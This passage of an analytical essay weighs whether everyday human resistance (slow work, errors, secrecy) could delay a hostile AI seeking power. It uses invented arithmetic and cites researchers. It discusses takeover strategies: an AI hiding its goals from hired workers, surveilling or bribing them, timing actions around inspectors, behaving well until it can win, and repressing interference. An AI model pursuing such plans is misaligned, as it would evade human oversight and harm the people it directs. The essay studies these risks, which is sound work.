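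Lee thinks an AI would need tens of millions of people until robots can do nearly everything, because someone has to be at the mine in Chile, up the telephone pole and in the crawl space under the house. He accepts that an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doesn't think they would put up with it. History gives him only limited support, since slaves resisted quietly but still endured far worse for generations.

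Researchers also disagree about whether people would resist if AI gained power gradually. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that "gradual disempowerment" could occur without any AI seizing power, as AI replaced people in the economy, culture and government and they lost their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat the public as onlookers. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as a government listening to its citizens less as it needs them less, but hardly any that slows it down, such as a backlash.

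Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The modern examples include hunger strikes, the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 and attempts to corrupt AI training data. Corrupting data comes closest to everyday resistance, because it can pass for ordinary error. The others were open and organized. They support the claim that people will object to AI more than the claim that quiet objections would work. Jedlička also grants that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived.

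### A tax or a veto

Friction can slow an AI's plan or make it more expensive, like a tax, or stop it, like a veto. Arithmetic with invented figures shows the difference.

Suppose an AI employs a hundred workers who could finish a job in a hundred days, but they withhold a fifth of their labor. The job now takes 125 days, though the AI could still finish in a hundred by employing 125 workers. If the workers withhold half their labor, the job takes twice as long, and even if they withhold nine-tenths, it eventually gets done. Slow work alone therefore delays the job or raises its cost, but doesn't stop an AI that has enough time or money.

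Mistakes can do more damage, because many plans fail if any one step fails. Suppose a plan has twenty steps and each has a 95 percent chance of success. The chance that all of them succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36 percent. If more careful workers would have got each step right 99 percent of the time, the whole plan would have had an 82 percent chance. A little carelessness at every step has cut its chances by more than half.

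But the AI can often try again. If each step allows one independent retry, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 percent of the time. The chance that all twenty steps succeed then rises to about 95 percent, and on average the AI needs only one extra attempt in the whole plan.

Retries help much less if some steps allow only one attempt, or if nobody notices that a step has failed:

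| How the AI deals with failures | Chance that all twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|
| It never retries | 36% |
| It retries any failed step once | 95% |
| It retries once, but five of the steps allow only one attempt | 75% |
| It retries once, but notices only half of the failures | 59% |

The retry must also be independent of the first attempt. If a step failed because the only crew who can do it don't want it done, asking them again won't help. Friction therefore matters most where few people can do a step, where bad work is hard to spot, or where there is no second chance. It matters less for digging a power cable trench, because plenty of people can do it and anyone can check the result. It matters more for adjusting a chip-making machine, because far fewer people can do it and a slightly wrong setting might spoil a lot of chips before anyone found the cause.

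Automation reduces workers' ability to slow an AI down much faster than it removes their ability to stop it. Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest. Suppose a job takes a hundred hours, and a person does one of them. If that person withholds a fifth of their effort, the job takes a hundred hours and fifteen minutes. But if they refuse to work and nobody else can do their part, the job never gets finished. The last human workers might therefore still be able to stop an AI if they all refused, but they would be few enough for the AI to choose them carefully and pay them very well.

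The losses from worker friction could be large and still leave an AI far ahead. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a stage in which AI directs human workers before robots replace them. They estimate, very roughly, that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better individual work would double output, better-run organizations would triple it, and an influx of former office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Multiplied together, these gains come to twelvefold, which they round down to ten.

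The first doubling assumes that ordinary workers can be made to work almost as fast as the best ones, which foot-dragging would prevent. By this estimate, if workers refused to speed up at all, the AI would produce half of what it could have, but the other two factors would still raise output to six times today's level.

### How an AI could reduce friction

Planters had to pay overseers, and each could watch only one field at a time. In Davidson and Hadshar's account, workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI monitors and advises each of them in real time. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. At that scale, each worker could have their own AI supervisor.

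Such an AI could also compare a crew with thousands of other crews doing the same job, so the crew couldn't hide its slowness by having everyone work at the same moderate pace. It would have more trouble catching a mechanic who hears a bearing grinding and says nothing, because there may be no sign that he heard it. People also sometimes break more rules when they feel watched, as happened in some of the workplace experiments.

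Good pay might work better than surveillance. Suppose each of a hundred workers earns $100 a day and withholds a fifth of their labor. Hiring another 25 to make up the loss costs $2,500 a day. Raising the original workers' pay to $120 costs $2,000, so the AI should raise pay if that would get them to work at full speed. Bales argues more broadly that trade may suit an AI better than force. If an AI attacked people, they would probably fight back, perhaps by trying to shut it down using other AI systems they still controlled.

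An AI could also keep its workers from learning what they were working toward. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people. They collected 303 job postings, about a third of which came through software connections rather than the ordinary web page. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median posting drew 29 applications. Workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose. Nearly all the postings, including every one that came through software, labeled the employer as human, so workers couldn't rely on the label to tell whether they were working for an AI.

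People who don't know an AI's goal have no reason to resist it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that responsibility becomes diffuse when a person gives a task to an AI agent and the agent hires someone else to do part of it. Employers on RentAHuman had filled few of the places they advertised, so Mehta and Deshkumar's study shows that people will apply for such work but gives little evidence of how well they do it. One of the two researchers applied for a small job, did it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. An employer who treats people this way will probably not get careful work from them for long.

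Secrecy also has a drawback for the AI. The Stockholm baristas could correct Mona about the eggs because they knew what the eggs were for. A worker who gets one small piece of a secret project can't catch that sort of mistake. The AI would then face less deliberate resistance but possibly more accidental error.

Robots that could replace human workers would end this friction. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI systems could survive and multiply within ten years even if every human died. Lee puts the chance of this within twenty years at under 10 percent, and his median guess is fifty years. He stresses that robots still have poor hands and break down often, while Cotra thinks the main limit has been the software that controls them. If she is right, better AI will remove much of the need for human workers, and friction will matter for a much shorter time.

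### What would make friction harder to overcome

Skilled workers whose knowledge nobody has written down would be the hardest to replace. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know odd details about particular machines. Skilled work also requires care, so an AI that frightened these workers might get worse results, as Fenoaltea found with skilled slaves.

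Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. Much of the training data might come from the workers themselves. A camera installed to catch shirking also records how technicians do the job, so these workers may lose their leverage just by working normally.

Workers would also resist more if they knew what the AI was trying to do and knew that others knew. A technician who notices something odd may assume there is a good explanation, or may expect colleagues to think the worry is silly. A credible public warning could quickly change this, but it wouldn't unite everyone. Jedlička expects that people who make their living from AI could become a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that would defend it against its opponents.

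Rival employers or governments would give workers somewhere to go, as the Union army did for slaves. An engineer who left a hostile AI for its rival would weaken one and strengthen the other. Bales thinks that if several AI systems were competing for power, people might be able to ally with some against others. A single AI that controlled all the jobs would be much harder to leave.

When an AI faces a deadline, slow work by humans can defeat its project instead of only delaying it. If slow work stretches a hundred-day job to 125 days, the job is merely late as long as the AI can wait. But it fails if inspectors will shut the project down on day 110. An AI might avoid this by starting early or waiting for a better time. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that mostly behave themselves until they see a real chance of winning, and systems that patient would have few deadlines they hadn't chosen. Their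 strongest reason to hurry would probably be a competitor, such as a newer AI with different goals.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a hostile AI's plan would take four years and friction stretches it to five. The extra year could be decisive if people discover the plan and need a few months to stop it, but if nobody discovers it, the AI succeeds a year later.

Everyday resistance is a poor way to raise the alarm, because the people who practice it try not to be noticed. A worker who feigns ignorance misleads both the AI and any official who later asks why the project is behind. Construction projects often run late, so a delay would not look suspicious to outsiders. Workers would do more good by telling a regulator or a journalist what they had seen, though that is riskier than working slowly.

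Governments can sometimes respond to a danger quickly. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. But that model was public and its abilities were already known. A government that first has to find the threat, and then agree that it is real, could easily take a year to do so. Friction slows officials too. If the AI needs four years and the government needs four years and five months, the government will still be too late if friction makes both take 25% longer.

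Rapid growth would also make any given loss less important. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that rate, it would take about four months to make up for losing a fifth of its output. Cotra considers a wider set of obstacles, including regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks, and doubts that they would delay the AI industry's use of new capabilities by more than a couple of years.

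Friction therefore probably delays an AI's goals by months or a few years, and would delay them more now than later because AI still depends on so many people. If *AI as Normal Technology* is right that the whole process will take decades, people would have time to respond even without deliberate resistance. Extra delay is most useful if change is fast and someone is already prepared to act.

### How resistance could backfire

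Slow work also gives an AI, or the company that runs it, a reason to buy robots sooner. Suppose a person does a unit of work for $100 and a robot does it for $120, so the employer keeps the person. If the workers do a fifth less work for the same pay, each unit of human work costs $125, and the robot becomes cheaper.

Disguising the slowness wouldn't prevent this, because an employer comparing costs doesn't care whether the workers are clumsy or defiant. Working slowly also gives each worker an easier day immediately, but everyone loses their jobs later, when the robots arrive. The women of Sedaka had good reasons to resist, and farmers still replaced them.

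Cotra expects companies to automate as fast as they can whether or not their workers resist, so in her account foot-dragging would speed up the arrival of robots only slightly. It might do more to increase surveillance, which employers can install much sooner than they can replace a workforce. Jacobin's *The Sorcerer’s Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* argues that AI still depends wholly on human labor, but that past technological revolutions left workers more closely watched. Cameras that an employer installs to stop pilfering would still be there if the workers later wanted to organize a strike. Jedlička similarly warns that a failed upheaval can strengthen the existing order for decades.

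An AI might also respond more harshly than its losses would justify. Bales considers AI systems whose goals cover long periods and large scales, so that more is always better. Such a system might treat even minor human interference as a threat, because any interference slightly reduces what it achieves, and might repress people to prevent it. A planter who was making enough money could ignore a missing hog, but a system for which no amount is enough would ignore it only if catching the thief took more resources than the hog was worth.

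If robots replaced the workers, human mistakes and delays would no longer be a problem for the AI. Bales notes that the AI would also lose one of its reasons not to harm the workers.
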